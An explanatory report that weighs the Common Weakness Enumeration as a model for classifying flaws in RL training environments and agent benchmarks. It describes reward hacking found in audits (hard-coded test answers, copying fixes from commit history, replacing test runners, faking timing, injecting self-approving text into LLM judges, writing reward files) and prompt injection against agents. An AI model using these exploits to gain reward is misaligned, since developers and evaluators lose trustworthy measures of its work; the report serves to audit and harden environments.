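# Software weakness enumerations as a model for classifying flaws in reinforcement-learning environments

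## What is a flaw in a training environment, and why compare it with a software weakness?

A software weakness enumeration is a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that leave programs open to attack. The best known is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which gives each kind of mistake a number, a description and advice on avoiding it. Reinforcement-learning environments, where developers train language models by trial and reward, also contain mistakes, and these can let a model learn to collect reward without doing the task. Researchers have begun to describe these mistakes in security terms. How much more they can borrow from security depends on how similar the two kinds of mistake are.

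### How training in an environment works

A language model receives a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and a set of actions it can take, like running code or editing files. It makes an attempt, an automatic checker scores the result, and the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. This repeats over many tasks, with many attempts at each. Several of the 18 people in the industry who answered Barber and Denain's questions for the research group Epoch AI said that a task should yield at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, because the model can't learn from a task it fails every time.

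The *environment* consists of the task, the tools and workspace the model uses, and the procedure that scores the result. The scoring procedure is the *verifier* (many authors write "grader"), and the model being trained is the *learner*. Some people in industry use "environment" for the workspace alone.

The update depends only on the reward. The task author's intent affects training only as far as the verifier checks for it, and verifiers mostly check for proxies. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the standard examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing tests for working code. *Reward hacking* means earning high reward without doing what the task was meant to require. An *environment flaw* is a property of the environment that allows reward to diverge from intended success.

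### A sorting task with three tests

Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts any list of whole numbers into ascending order. The verifier runs the function on three lists, (3, 1, 2), (5, 4) and (9, 7, 8, 7), and the learner can read all three tests in its workspace. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes all three tests and 0 otherwise. An attempt with a real sorting procedure earns 1, but so does an attempt that stores the three answers and returns every other list unchanged.

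The flaw is that the tests check only three lists, and the learner can see which ones. This was true before any model tried the task, and it would stay true if every model solved the task honestly. The exploit is the hard-coding, which is one of several ways to use the flaw. A function that sorts only lists of four numbers or fewer would also pass.

Suppose the learner makes eight attempts, of which two sort properly, three hard-code the answers and three fail. The average reward is 5/8. Algorithms such as GRPO, which compare attempts at the same task, make each attempt more or less likely according to how far its reward is above or below that average. In the simplest version, each of the five passing attempts gets a weight of +3/8 and each failure gets −5/8. Each hard-coded attempt is therefore reinforced as strongly as each honest one, and there are more of them. The learner may never see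 those three lists again, so any lasting effect would be a broader tendency to read the tests and write whatever satisfies them. How far that tendency extends to other tasks depends on the dynamics of training.

The task is hard to repair. If the verifier generates fresh random lists and checks only that the output is in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list passes, so the verifier must also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input. Random tests can still miss cheating if the randomness repeats. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes a submitted fix that recognised the test's random generator by its seeds and looked up the answers in a table.

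That fix came from real training data. Rajan took 873 attempts that had been used to train an open coding model, each selected because it passed its task's tests, and ran them alongside the reference fixes. In 169 cases (19.4%), the attempt gave a different answer from the reference fix on an input that the bug report describes. A reviewing model judged 60 of these attempts (6.9% of the total) to be plainly wrong, and two further model reviews put the rate between 6.4% and 10.5%. No person labelled the cases, so the rate is approximate, but the pattern clearly exists because the differences showed up when the code ran.

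A verifier commits a *false acceptance* when it rewards a wrong or unearned result, and a *false rejection* when it rejects a correct one. For example, the sorting verifier would commit a false rejection if it rejected a function that sorts the list in place when the instructions never asked for a new list. Changing a verifier to prevent one error tends to produce the other.

This kind of flaw also differs from noise. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of test suites used as rewards, cites evidence that training tolerates random errors in up to 15% of verdicts with little loss, because the errors vary from one attempt to the next and average out. A gap in a task's tests, by contrast, is present on every attempt, and the only error it causes is rewarding wrong code.

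### The same distinctions in software security

An inventory website might let users log in and search their own items by name. If the program builds each search by pasting the user's text into a command in SQL, the language programs use to communicate with databases, the database treats any SQL in that text as part of the command. A user can then type text that cancels the condition limiting the search to his own items, and the site returns everyone's items. *CWE-89*, the entry for this mistake in the list maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, describes nearly the same case.

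The *weakness* is the type of mistake, in this case building commands out of unchecked input, and it can occur in many products. The *vulnerability* is one occurrence that an attacker can use, in this case the search box in this product. The *exploit* is the specific text the attacker types. That text does its damage by crossing a *trust boundary*, the line where data or code from a less trusted party reaches a more trusted one.

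All of this depends on a *security policy*, the stated rules on who may do what. Here the rule is that users see only their own items, and without it the long search result would not be a breach. MITRE's glossary uses the same idea when it defines an attacker as someone who tries to reach behaviours or resources outside the product's "intended control sphere for that actor". Security reviewers also write a *threat model*, which describes what they are protecting, from whom, and what that party can see and do.

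Most of these terms fit the sorting task easily. Tests that cover too few cases are a type of mistake, this task is one occurrence of it, and the stored answers are the exploit. The security policy is harder to apply. The learner was supposed to submit a function and did, so it broke no rule about access. It departed only from the purpose of the exercise, which the verifier did not check. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a vulnerability as something whose exploitation harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, and it is a stretch to say that any of those suffered here. NIST's *weakness*, a glossary page of the US standards institute, includes a looser definition, a "defect or characteristic that may lead to undesirable behavior", which the three tests plainly meet.

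### The case for the comparison

The strongest reason to borrow from security is that environment makers repeat one another's mistakes. Many coding tasks start from a real software project as it stood just before somebody fixed a bug. If the workspace includes the project's later version history, the model can find the answer there. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a careful author must prevent this. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, recount that the model IQuest-Coder-V1 took roughly a quarter of its correct answers on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, from the commit history. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on a training system for coding agents, reports the same behaviour in that system's pipeline, at rates between 4.6% and 20.5% before the developers collapsed the history into a single commit.

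Wang and colleagues then audited ten popular benchmarks for AI agents and found 219 flaws, all of which fit into eight recurring classes. Benchmarks measure models and do not necessarily train them, but they have the same parts as training environments, and developers use many task sets for both.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that fixes can also transfer between tasks. The tasks in KernelBench ask for fast code for graphics processors and share one scoring program. That program measured speed with a clock that the submitted code could alter, so a single exploit faked a speed-up on every task. Similarly, MITRE's entry on SQL injection describes one attack string that worked against many different programs in 2008. When the team let automated repairers share their fixes across KernelBench tasks,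 the final verifier for one task consisted entirely of code written for 13 others. Fixes will transfer less easily between tasks that, unlike these, share no code.

Estimates of the *hack rate*, the share of tasks on which an agent can obtain full reward without doing the task, are high but inconsistent. Zhong and colleagues had three leading models attack 1,968 command-line tasks without seeing the verifiers' code, and found 323 (16%) hackable. In a follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, an overlapping team (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 of 1,860 (22%). Both papers report 3,632 successful attacks, yet the number of hackable tasks in the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 13 of 89 in the first to 47 of 89 in the second. Estimates also depend on the attacking model. Rajan found 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench tasks hackable with one model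 and 57.8% with a stronger one. This sensitivity to method is a reason to adopt common definitions.

The way environments are produced makes the same flaws likely to recur. Specialist start-ups, data-labelling firms, software companies and the AI developers' own teams all build them. Barber and Denain's respondents put a typical price at $200 to $2,000 per task and named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset of hackable tasks, attributes such tasks partly to pressure to ship quickly, often without thorough adversarial review. MITRE makes a similar case for its own list in *New to CWE*, arguing that developers with very different coding practices can all introduce the same types of weakness.

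Developers usually repair one verifier at a time. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes a typical case in which the model being trained began to fill its answers with strings of increasingly complex code, which led the language model acting as judge to pass wrong results. The developers added a style check that stopped the exploit, but this did not protect other environments that use a language model as a judge. Larger repair efforts take a lot of work. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, after which a single round of attacks still succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

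### The case for doubt

In security, the attacker is an outsider. The owner of the inventory site did not create the intruder, and the break-in did not change the intruder. In training, the developer is building the model that exploits the flaw, and each successful exploit feeds into the next update. Rogero calls it almost a tautology that successful hacking during training strengthens the tendency to hack in later versions of the model. The flaw therefore harms the model more than the environment, which may be fully restored by the next day.

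Unlike a burglar, the learner also doesn't have to think of a shortcut before taking it. Training samples many attempts and reinforces whichever ones score, including those that reached the shortcut by accident. The developer can also address the problem without changing the environment, by changing the learner's instructions or the training procedure, which are remedies a site owner doesn't have.

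These differences affect some parts of the comparison more than others. A project that includes its own future commit history has the same flaw whoever reads it, so flaws can still be named and sorted in much the same way. The differences matter more for judging how much harm a flaw does, and for any threat model that assumes a fixed opponent.

### What there is to borrow

Most record-keeping in software security uses three public systems. CWE lists types of weakness to give developers and toolmakers a common language for them. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) has one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same issue, as the CVE Program's *About CVE* explains. CVSS (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System) condenses a vulnerability's main characteristics into a severity score from 0 to 10. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*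 warns that this score is not a measure of risk.

Environment review might take four things from these systems and the practices around them:

- a hierarchy of flaw types, in which the three-test sorting task would sit beside other tasks whose tests cover too little;
- review methods, above all threat modeling and secure code review, which might catch such a task before any model trains on it;
- severity scores, to help a team with hundreds of flawed tasks decide which to repair first;
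- identifiers with a public catalogue. Barber and Denain report that suppliers sell some environments to several AI developers at once, and an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much. A flaw in a shared environment can therefore sit in several companies' training runs, and without a common name for it each company has to discover it alone.

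## How does the Common Weakness Enumeration classify flaws, and how consistently is it applied?

A hierarchy of environment flaws would need levels of detail, definitions, and rules for choosing between neighbouring types. CWE has had twenty years to develop these. Researchers have also audited the labels on more than 15,000 vulnerabilities and found that few were plainly wrong but a great many were vaguer than necessary.

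### Origins

In the 1970s, two research projects, RISOS and Protection Analysis, sorted security flaws by type. RISOS defined seven categories of operating-system flaw, according to *A Software Flaw Taxonomy*, and Protection Analysis produced a similar scheme.

CWE's makers started instead from individual vulnerabilities. By the mid-2000s the CVE list had named thousands of them, but there was no settled vocabulary for the mistakes behind them. According to MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*, similar problems went by different names, and some descriptions covered the attack or the damage but not the condition that made it possible. MITRE staff sorted more than 1,500 CVE records into about 290 types and called the result PLOVER (Preliminary List of Vulnerability Examples for Researchers). It became the main source for the first draft of CWE, as Martin,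 Barnum and Christey (2007), three of CWE's makers, explained.

The draft's successors also drew on outside lists, including the 2005 paper "Seven Pernicious Kingdoms", in which Katrina Tsipenyuk, Brian Chess and Gary McGraw sorted coding errors into broad groups. CWE still contains their Environment group as entry 2. Their definition, which MITRE's *7PK* entry quotes, covers "everything that is outside of the source code" but still critical to security, such as server settings. This use of "environment" is unrelated to training environments.

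MITRE put the first public draft of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) on the CVE website on 15 March 2006, opened a separate CWE site that September and released version 1.0 in September 2008. The US Department of Homeland Security sponsored the work.

### From pillar to variant

CWE describes weaknesses at four levels of detail, which differ in how much the description specifies. MITRE counts five "dimensions" that a description can specify: the behaviour that goes wrong, the property it damages, the resource involved, the technology and the programming language. In MITRE's *Comprehensive Categorization for Software Assurance Trends*, a *class* specifies one or two of these, a *base* two or three, and a *variant* three to five. A *pillar* is more abstract than all three and represents a theme.

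One real branch runs as follows:

- **CWE-284, Improper Access Control (pillar).** The product fails to keep unauthorised people or programs away from a resource.
- **CWE-269, Improper Privilege Management (class).** The product does not properly assign, modify, track or check privileges.
- **CWE-266, Incorrect Privilege Assignment (base).** The product gives a privilege to an actor that should not have it.
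- **CWE-9, J2EE Misconfiguration: Weak Access Permissions for EJB Methods (variant).** In an older Java framework for business software, the developer grants overly broad rights to call a component's methods.

Each level is more specific than the one above it. The class narrows access in general to privileges, the base narrows that to assigning privileges, and the variant specifies the technology. The numbers identify entries but don't encode their position in the hierarchy, so CWE-9 can sit below CWE-266.

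The levels differ most in what a developer can do with them. MITRE defines a base entry as one with enough detail for specific methods of detection and prevention. A developer can learn which setting to check from CWE-9, but only that access matters from CWE-284.

An entry in the hierarchy can have more than one parent. MITRE lists stack-based buffer overflow, a variant in which a program writes past the end of a temporary storage area, under both out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) and access of memory after the end of a buffer (CWE-788). Both parents are correct, so no single path through the hierarchy identifies the entry.

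### Views and categories

A *view* is a selection or arrangement of entries for a particular purpose, either as a flat list or with relationships shown. MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0* has three main views. The software view (699) groups weaknesses by concepts common in development, the hardware view (1194) groups them by concepts common in chip design, and the research view (1000) organises them by behaviour at several levels of abstraction. *The Evolution of the CWE Development and Research Views* (2008), by CWE's technical lead Steve Christey, traces how the software and research views came about. According to MITRE's summary of a companion paper comparing the two, the software view has some similarities with Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, while the research view was a new approach.

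A weakness can therefore be grouped with different weaknesses in different views. View 1400 puts every weakness into exactly one group, which makes trends easier to count. In describing this view, MITRE concedes that weaknesses "defy strict categorization along only one characteristic" and calls the arrangement forced.

The groups in that view are *categories*, which MITRE renamed *groupings* in October 2026. They are easy to confuse with pillars because both are broad, but a pillar describes a mistake, such as failing to restrict access, while a category collects entries with a common feature that may not be a mistake. "7PK - Environment", for instance, refers to a place where things go wrong, so a developer who saw it on a vulnerability would not learn what to fix. MITRE has discouraged labelling vulnerabilities with categories since 2019, and it marks these entries "prohibited" for that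 purpose.

### Weaknesses in combination

In a comment on the blog Shostack + Friends (2006), a member of the CWE project said that one of the biggest challenges for classification is that most vulnerabilities are not "atomic", meaning that they need more than one mistake. His example was the symbolic link, a file that points to another file.

Suppose a program with high privileges stores temporary data in a shared folder. It checks that no file with the chosen name exists, then writes to that name. An attacker who guesses the name can, between the check and the write, use it for a link to an important system file, which the program then overwrites. The attack needs a guessable name, a gap between the check and the write, a folder where the attacker can create files, and a name that can be redirected to another file. If the developer removes any one of these, the attack fails.

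CWE uses the term *composite* for a set of weaknesses that must all be present at the same time, as in CWE-61. In a *chain*, one weakness leads to the next. In CWE-680, for example, a calculation produces a number too large for its storage, and the number wraps round to a small one. The program then reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. Someone who has to give that vulnerability one label could reasonably choose the arithmetic error or the bad write.

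### What one entry contains

The entry for SQL injection, CWE-89, is typical. It gives a name, a definition and a level (base), and links to related entries such as its parent, CWE-943, which covers injection into database queries of any kind. Other fields cover when in development the mistake tends to arise, the platforms it affects, what an attacker gains from it, and how to detect and prevent it. The examples include short code samples with the flaw explained and references to real CVE records. A content history dates each change.

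The most important field for labelling, which was added later, records whether MITRE allows, discourages or prohibits using an entry as a label, and why. MITRE asks people to choose the most specific allowed entry that describes the root cause, and to avoid entries that describe only the impact.

Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, found that CWE entries usually explain what a weakness is but rarely what it is not. When they built a tool to check labels, they had to write those boundaries themselves. For example, they specified that an out-of-bounds read only reads memory, while an out-of-bounds write changes it. A catalogue of environment flaws could include such boundaries from the start with little extra work.

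### CWE 5.0

MITRE released CWE 5.0 on 28 October 2026, with 956 weaknesses among 1,477 entries. It added only 16 weaknesses and retired three, but it made major changes to 1,179 entries. Much of the work went into Schema 8.0, a new data model that determines what an entry can record. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) gives the reasons for the main changes:

- "Category" became "grouping", because people had long confused categories with classes.
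- An entry can now state which dimensions it focuses on, and a link between two entries can state the dimension on which they differ. A link from parent to child might record that the child concerns a more specific kind of resource.
- A new field, "Technical_Nuance", holds explanations of finer distinctions.
- A new relationship, "Overlaps", covers the uncommon case in which entries partly cover the same ground.
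- Entries can use separate lifecycle phases for AI and for hardware, whose development does not always follow the usual stages of software.

Together, these changes let MITRE write down distinctions and overlaps that labellers previously had to work out for themselves. They won't settle every dispute, but people can refer to a stated difference between two entries when they disagree.

The revision also shows that correcting a data model late is disruptive. Some of the changes break existing software that reads the list, so MITRE released version 4.21 on the same day for organisations that still use the old format. That version includes some of the new information only as notes or in reduced form.

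### Entries for AI

CWE has few entries specific to AI. Version 4.20, released in April 2026, gathered four of them into a new grouping, CWE-1446, which appears as MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*:

- **CWE-1039 (class)** covers recognition systems that fail to detect or handle inputs somebody has subtly altered to fool them.
- **CWE-1426 (base)** covers products that do not properly check what a generative model produces.
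- **CWE-1427 (base)** covers products that build prompts from outside input without making sure the model can tell that input from the developer's instructions. Most people know the resulting attack as prompt injection.
- **CWE-1434 (base)** covers unsafe settings for a running model, such as the parameter that controls how random its output is.

All four concern a model in use, and none concerns the way a developer trains one.

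MITRE explains in the same entry that there are so few because, as of version 4.20, it was "still difficult to distinguish common AI/ML related attacks from the underlying weaknesses", partly because recent research had concentrated on attacks. For example, a prompt injection attack might hide a command in an email that an assistant reads. The underlying weakness could be the missing separation between instructions and data, the assistant's permission to act on what it reads, or a failure to check the output, and each suggests a different repair. People who review training environments are also tempted to stop at identifying the attack, because the cheating is what they see in the training logs.

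MITRE says that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from ordinary software weaknesses in the code around a model. It also gives little weight to the distinction between instructions and data, because CWE mostly defines a weakness by insecure behaviour, whether that comes from code, configuration or data. In principle, this definition is broad enough to include behaviour that a model has learned. MITRE's *Working Groups (WGs) and Special Interest Groups (SIGs)* page describes a group that looks for AI weaknesses that CWE does not yet cover adequately.

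### One flaw, several classes

Entries must be clear, and competent people must also be able to agree on which one a given flaw belongs under. Bishop and Bailey raised this problem a decade before CWE in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (1996), arguing that a taxonomy should identify each thing uniquely, as biology does when it places every species at the end of a single path of kingdom, phylum and so on. With such a taxonomy, people could count the known flaws of each kind and decide where to put their effort.

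The two authors then tested three existing schemes: Protection Analysis, RISOS and a later one by Taimur Aslam. They showed that two security flaws could each go into several classes under all three.

The link attack shows how analysts can classify the same flaw differently and all be right. One who looks at the program sees a file that changed between the check and the write. Another looks at the operating system and sees two steps that should have been one. A third looks at the shared folder and finds that its permissions are too loose.

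CWE doesn't solve this problem, because an entry can have several parents and the new "Overlaps" relationship explicitly allows entries to overlap. MITRE asks labellers to find a flaw's root cause and choose an entry. Bishop and Bailey's objection therefore still applies, but more to the labelling than to the list. How well CWE works depends on how often labellers make the same choice.

### How often the labels hold up

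The best evidence on consistency is Nong and colleagues' audit of labels in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where NIST adds information to CVE records. The organisations that issue CVE records, such as GitHub and Red Hat, often supply their own CWE labels.

The team checked the database's labels on a sample of 15,556 vulnerabilities in open-source software, disclosed between 2017 and 2026, whose fixes are public. It couldn't train a tool on the same labels it was checking, so it had a language model write a structured description of each of the 842 entries that MITRE allows as labels. A second model then read the record, advisory, fix and code for each vulnerability and picked the closest match. When the pick differed from the database's label, a third model, from a different developer, judged whether that label was still defensible.

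| Outcome | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| The database's label matches the tool's choice exactly | 7,732 | 49.70% |
| The two labels overlap and both are defensible | 3,890 | 25.01% |
| The database's label is a defensible alternative | 990 | 6.36% |
| The evidence contradicts the database's label | 564 | 3.63% |
| The database's label is right and the tool is wrong | 2,380 | 15.30% |

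The tool made many mistakes of its own, so the first figure does not mean that half the labels are bad. It also could not assign any entry that MITRE discourages or prohibits, and the database used such entries for 2,536 of the vulnerabilities, or just over 16%. Excluding those vulnerabilities raises the exact match rate to at most about 59%.

The result for contradicted labels is the most reliable because people checked them. Two of the researchers independently reviewed all 564 cases and confirmed 434 as wrong, or 2.8% of the sample. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because in a separate test the judging model missed 8 of 50 labels known to be wrong, and nobody reviewed the cases it passed as acceptable.

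The labels varied much more in precision than in correctness. For cross-site scripting, a common web flaw in which a site shows one user's code to another, the label matched exactly in 89% of 2,506 cases. For the family of authorisation errors, it matched exactly in only 18% of 201 cases, but only 3% of those labels contradicted the evidence. The difference may come from how standard the vocabulary is. Nong and colleagues suggest this explanation for PHP software, where well-established web flaws dominate and the advisories and CWE definitions use similar terms. Environment flaws have no settled vocabulary yet, so their labels are more likely to follow the pattern of the authorisation errors.

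The rate of exact matches also varied with the organisation that issued the record. It ranged from 84% of 79 records from Wordfence, a security company for WordPress websites, to 39% of 324 from Red Hat, with GitHub at 46% of 7,599. MITRE's own records matched in 49% of 3,574 cases, although the database's analysts may have added some of those labels. Some of this variation probably reflects the kinds of flaw each organisation handles, since flaws in website plug-ins are often easy to label.

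Nong and colleagues also conclude that quality has declined, because the share of contradicted labels rose from 1–3% in 2017–2018 to 3–6% in 2021–2026. That conclusion depends heavily on the low shares in 2017 and 2018. The share peaked at 6.06% in 2019 and was 3.09% in 2026. Label accuracy barely varied with severity, and labels on critical vulnerabilities were no more accurate than labels on medium ones.

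### How labels go wrong

The largest group of confirmed errors, 23.1%, named a consequence instead of its cause. In one case, encryption software could reuse a number that must never repeat under the same key, which let attackers recover part of the secret material. The database classified this as exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200), although CWE has an entry for this kind of reuse (CWE-323). Anyone searching for or counting cases of that mistake would miss this one. A catalogue of environment flaws would invite the same error, because reward hacking is itself a consequence. If a model edits the tests, for example, the flaw is that the environment allowed it to edit them.

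In another 21.3% of cases, the label came from the right family but was the wrong entry. For example, a flaw in the text editor Vim let the program read past the end of a buffer, but the database recorded an out-of-bounds write. The database's simplified view of the enumeration may contribute to such errors, because it leaves out heap-based buffer overflow (CWE-122) and maps those cases to out-of-bounds write, even when the program only reads.

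A further 19.5% were injection flaws labeled with the wrong interpreter. For example, one program ran text from a log file as Python code, but the database recorded an injection into a data query. Most of the remaining errors were mix-ups between types of access control, discouraged entries from the wrong branch, or unsupported labels alongside correct ones.

A short list of corrections would not repair these mistakes, because the 434 errors involved 384 different pairs of wrong and right labels, and almost 95% of those pairs occurred only once. In four cases out of five, the right label belonged to a different family from the wrong one.

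### Agreement between people, databases and models

Agreement between people depends on how narrow the question is. Researchers usually measure it with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance. If two people agree on 95% of items and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is (0.95 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 0.875, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), an author and a doctoral student checked programs for each weakness on a fixed list and reached a kappa of 0.962. Nong and colleagues' reviewers reached 0.87 when they judged whether a suggested label was wrong. In both studies the options had already been narrowed, so neither figure measures agreement on the harder task of choosing freely among hundreds of entries.

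Vendors and the database sometimes label the same vulnerability differently. In one case, a service let a person who logged in through an outside provider take over an existing account with the same email address. The issuer labelled this improper authentication (CWE-287), and the database's analysts chose missing authentication (CWE-306). The issuer was right, because the provider did check who the person was. In another case, the record had the correct label when it appeared, and the database added an unsupported one three days later. Nong and colleagues report these as individual cases and give no rate. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared severity scores for 44,180 vulnerabilities that both sides had scored. For 194 of 266 issuers, the median vulnerability had a different value from the database's on at least one of the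 score's eight components.

Automatic labelling works better when the model can look for evidence. On a benchmark of 100 vulnerabilities, GPT-5.4-mini chose the right label 46% of the time from a single prompt, and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 did so 74% of the time. A classifier trained on labelled vulnerabilities reached 52%. Nong and colleagues' tool used GPT-5.4-mini for matching but let it fetch advisories, patches and source code, and reached 85% at about seven cents per vulnerability. All four scores are inflated because the team kept only vulnerabilities whose existing label both reviewers considered clearly correct.

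The links between CWE entries are useful even when the labels are imperfect. *SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows a code-writing model examples of past vulnerabilities and their fixes. On one benchmark, the model's first attempt was both correct and secure 64.7% of the time without this help. Choosing examples by similarity alone raised the figure to 73.4%, and also following CWE's links between related weaknesses added about four points, bringing it to 77.5%. The system also scored 85.2% on 13 weakness types for which it held no examples, so knowledge about one type seems to carry over to related types.

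### Labelling reports about AI agents

The closest existing case to environment review is a study of security problems in OpenClaw, a self-hosted AI assistant that can read files, run commands and use outside services. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) collected 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw and labelled them with CWE, assigning 521 labels of 59 types.

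Annotators first identified the reported behaviour, what it affected and which trust boundaries it involved, and split the report into separate problems. They then compared each problem with candidate entries, chose the most specific one that the evidence supported, and recorded their reason. If a report lacked technical detail, they kept a higher-level entry instead of guessing. They gave a report several labels only if it showed several distinct mechanisms, so that repeated symptoms of one mistake would not count twice. For example, one post received separate labels for a gateway open to anyone, weak credentials and missing logs.

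This is a sensible rule for incomplete evidence, but it makes the result depend on how much the reporter knew. Reddit users mostly described what went wrong in their own installations, while GitHub issues came closer to the code. The posts averaged two labels each and the issues barely more than one. The team sorted the labels into eight groups, and the most frequent labels in four of them were CWE-284, CWE-200, CWE-20 and CWE-400. All four are among the five discouraged entries that Nong and colleagues found most often in the vulnerability database. A count of these labels therefore reflects both how common a problem is and how often people describe it vaguely. Environment reviewers who can see the verifier's code could usually be more specific, but a report that only mentions a suspicious jump in reward would be assigned to the same broad entries.

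The two annotators in Akhond and colleagues' study agreed on 95.1% of the posts and 97.2% of the issues, with kappas of 0.875 and 0.905. These figures come from validating the reports before labelling, so they are weak evidence that two people would choose the same CWE entry.

The researchers also found that CWE labels did not fully explain why familiar weaknesses became dangerous in an agent. They added a second classification from the AI Vulnerability Database, a project that catalogues failures of AI systems, and described six mechanisms of their own. In one, the agent treats an email or web page as instructions. In another, it picks a tool with far broader privileges than the request needs. Each mechanism involves ordinary weaknesses that CWE can label separately, and the danger comes from how the model connects them.

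## How well do environment flaws fit a hierarchy like that?

The closest thing to a CWE for environments is a list of eight flaw classes that Wang and colleagues compiled for BenchJack, their tool for auditing AI agent benchmarks. Four match a CWE entry closely, three match loosely, and one, a mixture of unrelated mistakes, hardly matches any. The list has no levels and no links between classes. As a result, the paper files one SWE-bench flaw under different classes in two places.

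### Where the eight classes came from

Wang and colleagues derived their categories from individual cases, much as MITRE did with PLOVER, but used far fewer of them. They reviewed an earlier checklist for building agent benchmarks and published reports of reward hacking, including the IQuest-Coder-V1 case and an account by METR, which evaluates AI models, of hacking by OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They looked for the root cause of each problem in security terms and grouped the causes by ideas such as trust, privilege and isolation, which don't depend on how a particular benchmark works. Then they checked by hand that the eight groups covered every problem in their review.

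The later audit of ten benchmarks supports the list less than it appears to. All 219 flaws fell into the eight classes, but the instructions required the auditing model to give a verdict on each class and to label every flaw with one of the eight. A ninth kind of flaw would have gone unrecorded or received the nearest label. The team acknowledges that the list leans towards current agent benchmarks and may not cover newer ways of evaluating models.

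Each class is easiest to understand from one benchmark as the team found it:

- **Isolation failure.** The model and the verifier share a workspace or even a running process. In SkillsBench, which tests coding skills, the model had administrator rights in the same container (a sealed-off software workspace) where the verifier later ran its tests. It could replace the program that ran them.
- **Answers shipped with the test.** The model can reach the reference solution. NetArena, a benchmark on managing computer networks, published the questions and answers for 5,000 of its tasks in its public code repository.
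- **Code execution in the evaluator.** The verifier runs text that the model controls. In AgentBench's database tasks, the verifier treated some answers as Python code, so an answer could contain a program that changed how the verifier compared all later answers.
- **Injection into a language-model judge.** The judge cannot tell the model's answer from its own instructions. WebArena, a web-navigation benchmark, pasted the answer into the judge's prompt with nothing to mark where it began or ended. An answer that declared itself correct under the marking rules could look like guidance from the developers.
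- **Weak string matching.** The comparison accepts too much. Many WebArena tasks required only that the expected answer appear somewhere in the response, so if the right answer was 6, a response listing hundreds of numbers passed.
- **Evaluation logic gaps.** The verifier skips a check or rewards something easier than the task. MLE-bench, which sets machine-learning competitions, caught every error that occurred during scoring and returned an empty score, which later steps did not treat as a failure.
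- **Trusting untrusted output.** The verifier accepts data that the model could have written. FrontierSWE, a set of long coding tasks, took the reward from a file in a folder that the model could write to before scoring began. If scoring stopped early, the reward was whatever the model had left there.
- **Excessive permissions.** The model has abilities that the task doesn't need. AgentBench's database tasks only compare answers with a database, but their container ran with administrator rights and could control other containers on the host machine.

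### The eight classes beside CWE

| BenchJack class | Nearest CWE entry | Level | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | CWE-653, Improper Isolation or Compartmentalization | Class | Exact |
| Answers shipped with the test | CWE-552, Files or Directories Accessible to External Parties | Base | Loose |
| Code execution in the evaluator | CWE-95, Eval Injection | Variant | Exact |
| Injection into a language-model judge | CWE-1427, Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting | Base | Exact |
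| Weak string matching | CWE-187, Partial String Comparison | Variant | Loose |
| Evaluation logic gaps | CWE-755, Improper Handling of Exceptional Conditions | Class | One kind of gap only |
| Trusting untrusted output | CWE-345, Insufficient Verification of Data Authenticity | Class | Loose |
| Excessive permissions | CWE-250, Execution with Unnecessary Privileges | Base | Exact |

The entry for isolation failure fits environments closely. GCVE's *Improper Isolation or Compartmentalization*, a copy of CWE-653 in a European vulnerability database, describes a product that fails to separate functions, processes or resources "that require different privilege levels, rights, or permissions". A verifier needs the right to decide the reward and a learner must not have it, so running both in one container meets the definition. The recommended remedy, which is to split up the privileges and keep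 the connections between the parts few and tightly controlled, also applies to environments.

According to GCVE's record, this weakness differs from CWE-250 because isolation gives each privilege its own component, while CWE-250 concerns giving each component as few privileges as possible. SkillsBench had both flaws, because the model shared a container with the verifier and had administrator rights in it. Removing the administrator rights alone would have fixed only the CWE-250 flaw.

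For code execution, CWE is more precise than BenchJack's list. One NetArena application ran the model's answer as Python, while another passed the model's text to the operating system as a command. BenchJack puts both in a single class. CWE separates code injection from command injection, and it distinguishes operating system commands (CWE-78) from commands in general (CWE-77). Code injection and command injection need different repairs. A verifier can usually read an answer as plain data instead of running it, but a benchmark about operating a network has to run some commands, so it needs a short list of permitted ones.

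The flaw in WebArena's judge fits MITRE's prompt-injection entry, *CWE-1427*, without adjustment. The entry covers only faults in how the product builds the prompt, so cases such as jailbreaking or relying on an untrustworthy third-party source may belong elsewhere. A judge that accepts a wrong answer because the answer sounds confident therefore does not have this weakness. In its notes on AI entries, MITRE tells labellers to ask whether a weakness is unique to AI or is an ordinary one that occurs in AI software. Of the eight classes, only judge injection needs an AI entry.

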